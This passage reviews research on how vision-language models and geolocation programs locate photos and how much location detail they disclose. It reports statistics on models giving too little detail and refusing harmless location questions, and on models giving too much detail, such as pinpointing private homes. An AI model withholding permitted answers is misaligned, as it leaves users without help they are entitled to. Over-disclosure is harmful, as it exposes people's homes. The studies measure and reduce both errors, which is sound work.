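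Jiang and colleagues found that specialised location programs, which had seemed more dangerous than general VLMs, partly recognise the photographer instead of the place. In the street-view benchmark, 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other images were in the training data. When the researchers retrained the leading program, PLONK, without this overlap, its accuracy at identifying the country fell from 73.6% to 46.9%, well below both VLMs. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be better at locating images by photographers whose work isn't in the program's training data, and it takes no expertise to use.

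The VLMs' scores could be somewhat inflated, because their developers may have trained them on some of the same Flickr pictures. The average also doesn't show how often a model can locate a private home, since a public photo collection probably includes many recognisable sights.

Refusing every question about location would block harmless uses, such as identifying a monument in a holiday photo. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models match the detail of their answers to the scene. People had labelled each picture with the appropriate level of detail: a continent or region at most, a country or city, or an exact place. An exact answer might be appropriate for a landmark but not for a private home. Four small open models gave too much detail in 23.0% to 43.6% of their answers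 and too little in 9.1% to 40.8%.

Adding a privacy policy to the prompt mostly traded excessive detail for insufficient detail. For Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters, it cut excessive detail from 40.7% to 23.9% but raised insufficient detail from 20.6% to 40.7%. A method that adjusts the model's internal vectors according to the scene reduced both errors, to 28.0% and 17.7% respectively. The test's labels depend only on the picture, so even a perfect score would not measure whether a model takes the user's purpose into account, such as whether a photograph of a house was uploaded by its owner or by someone trying to find the owner.
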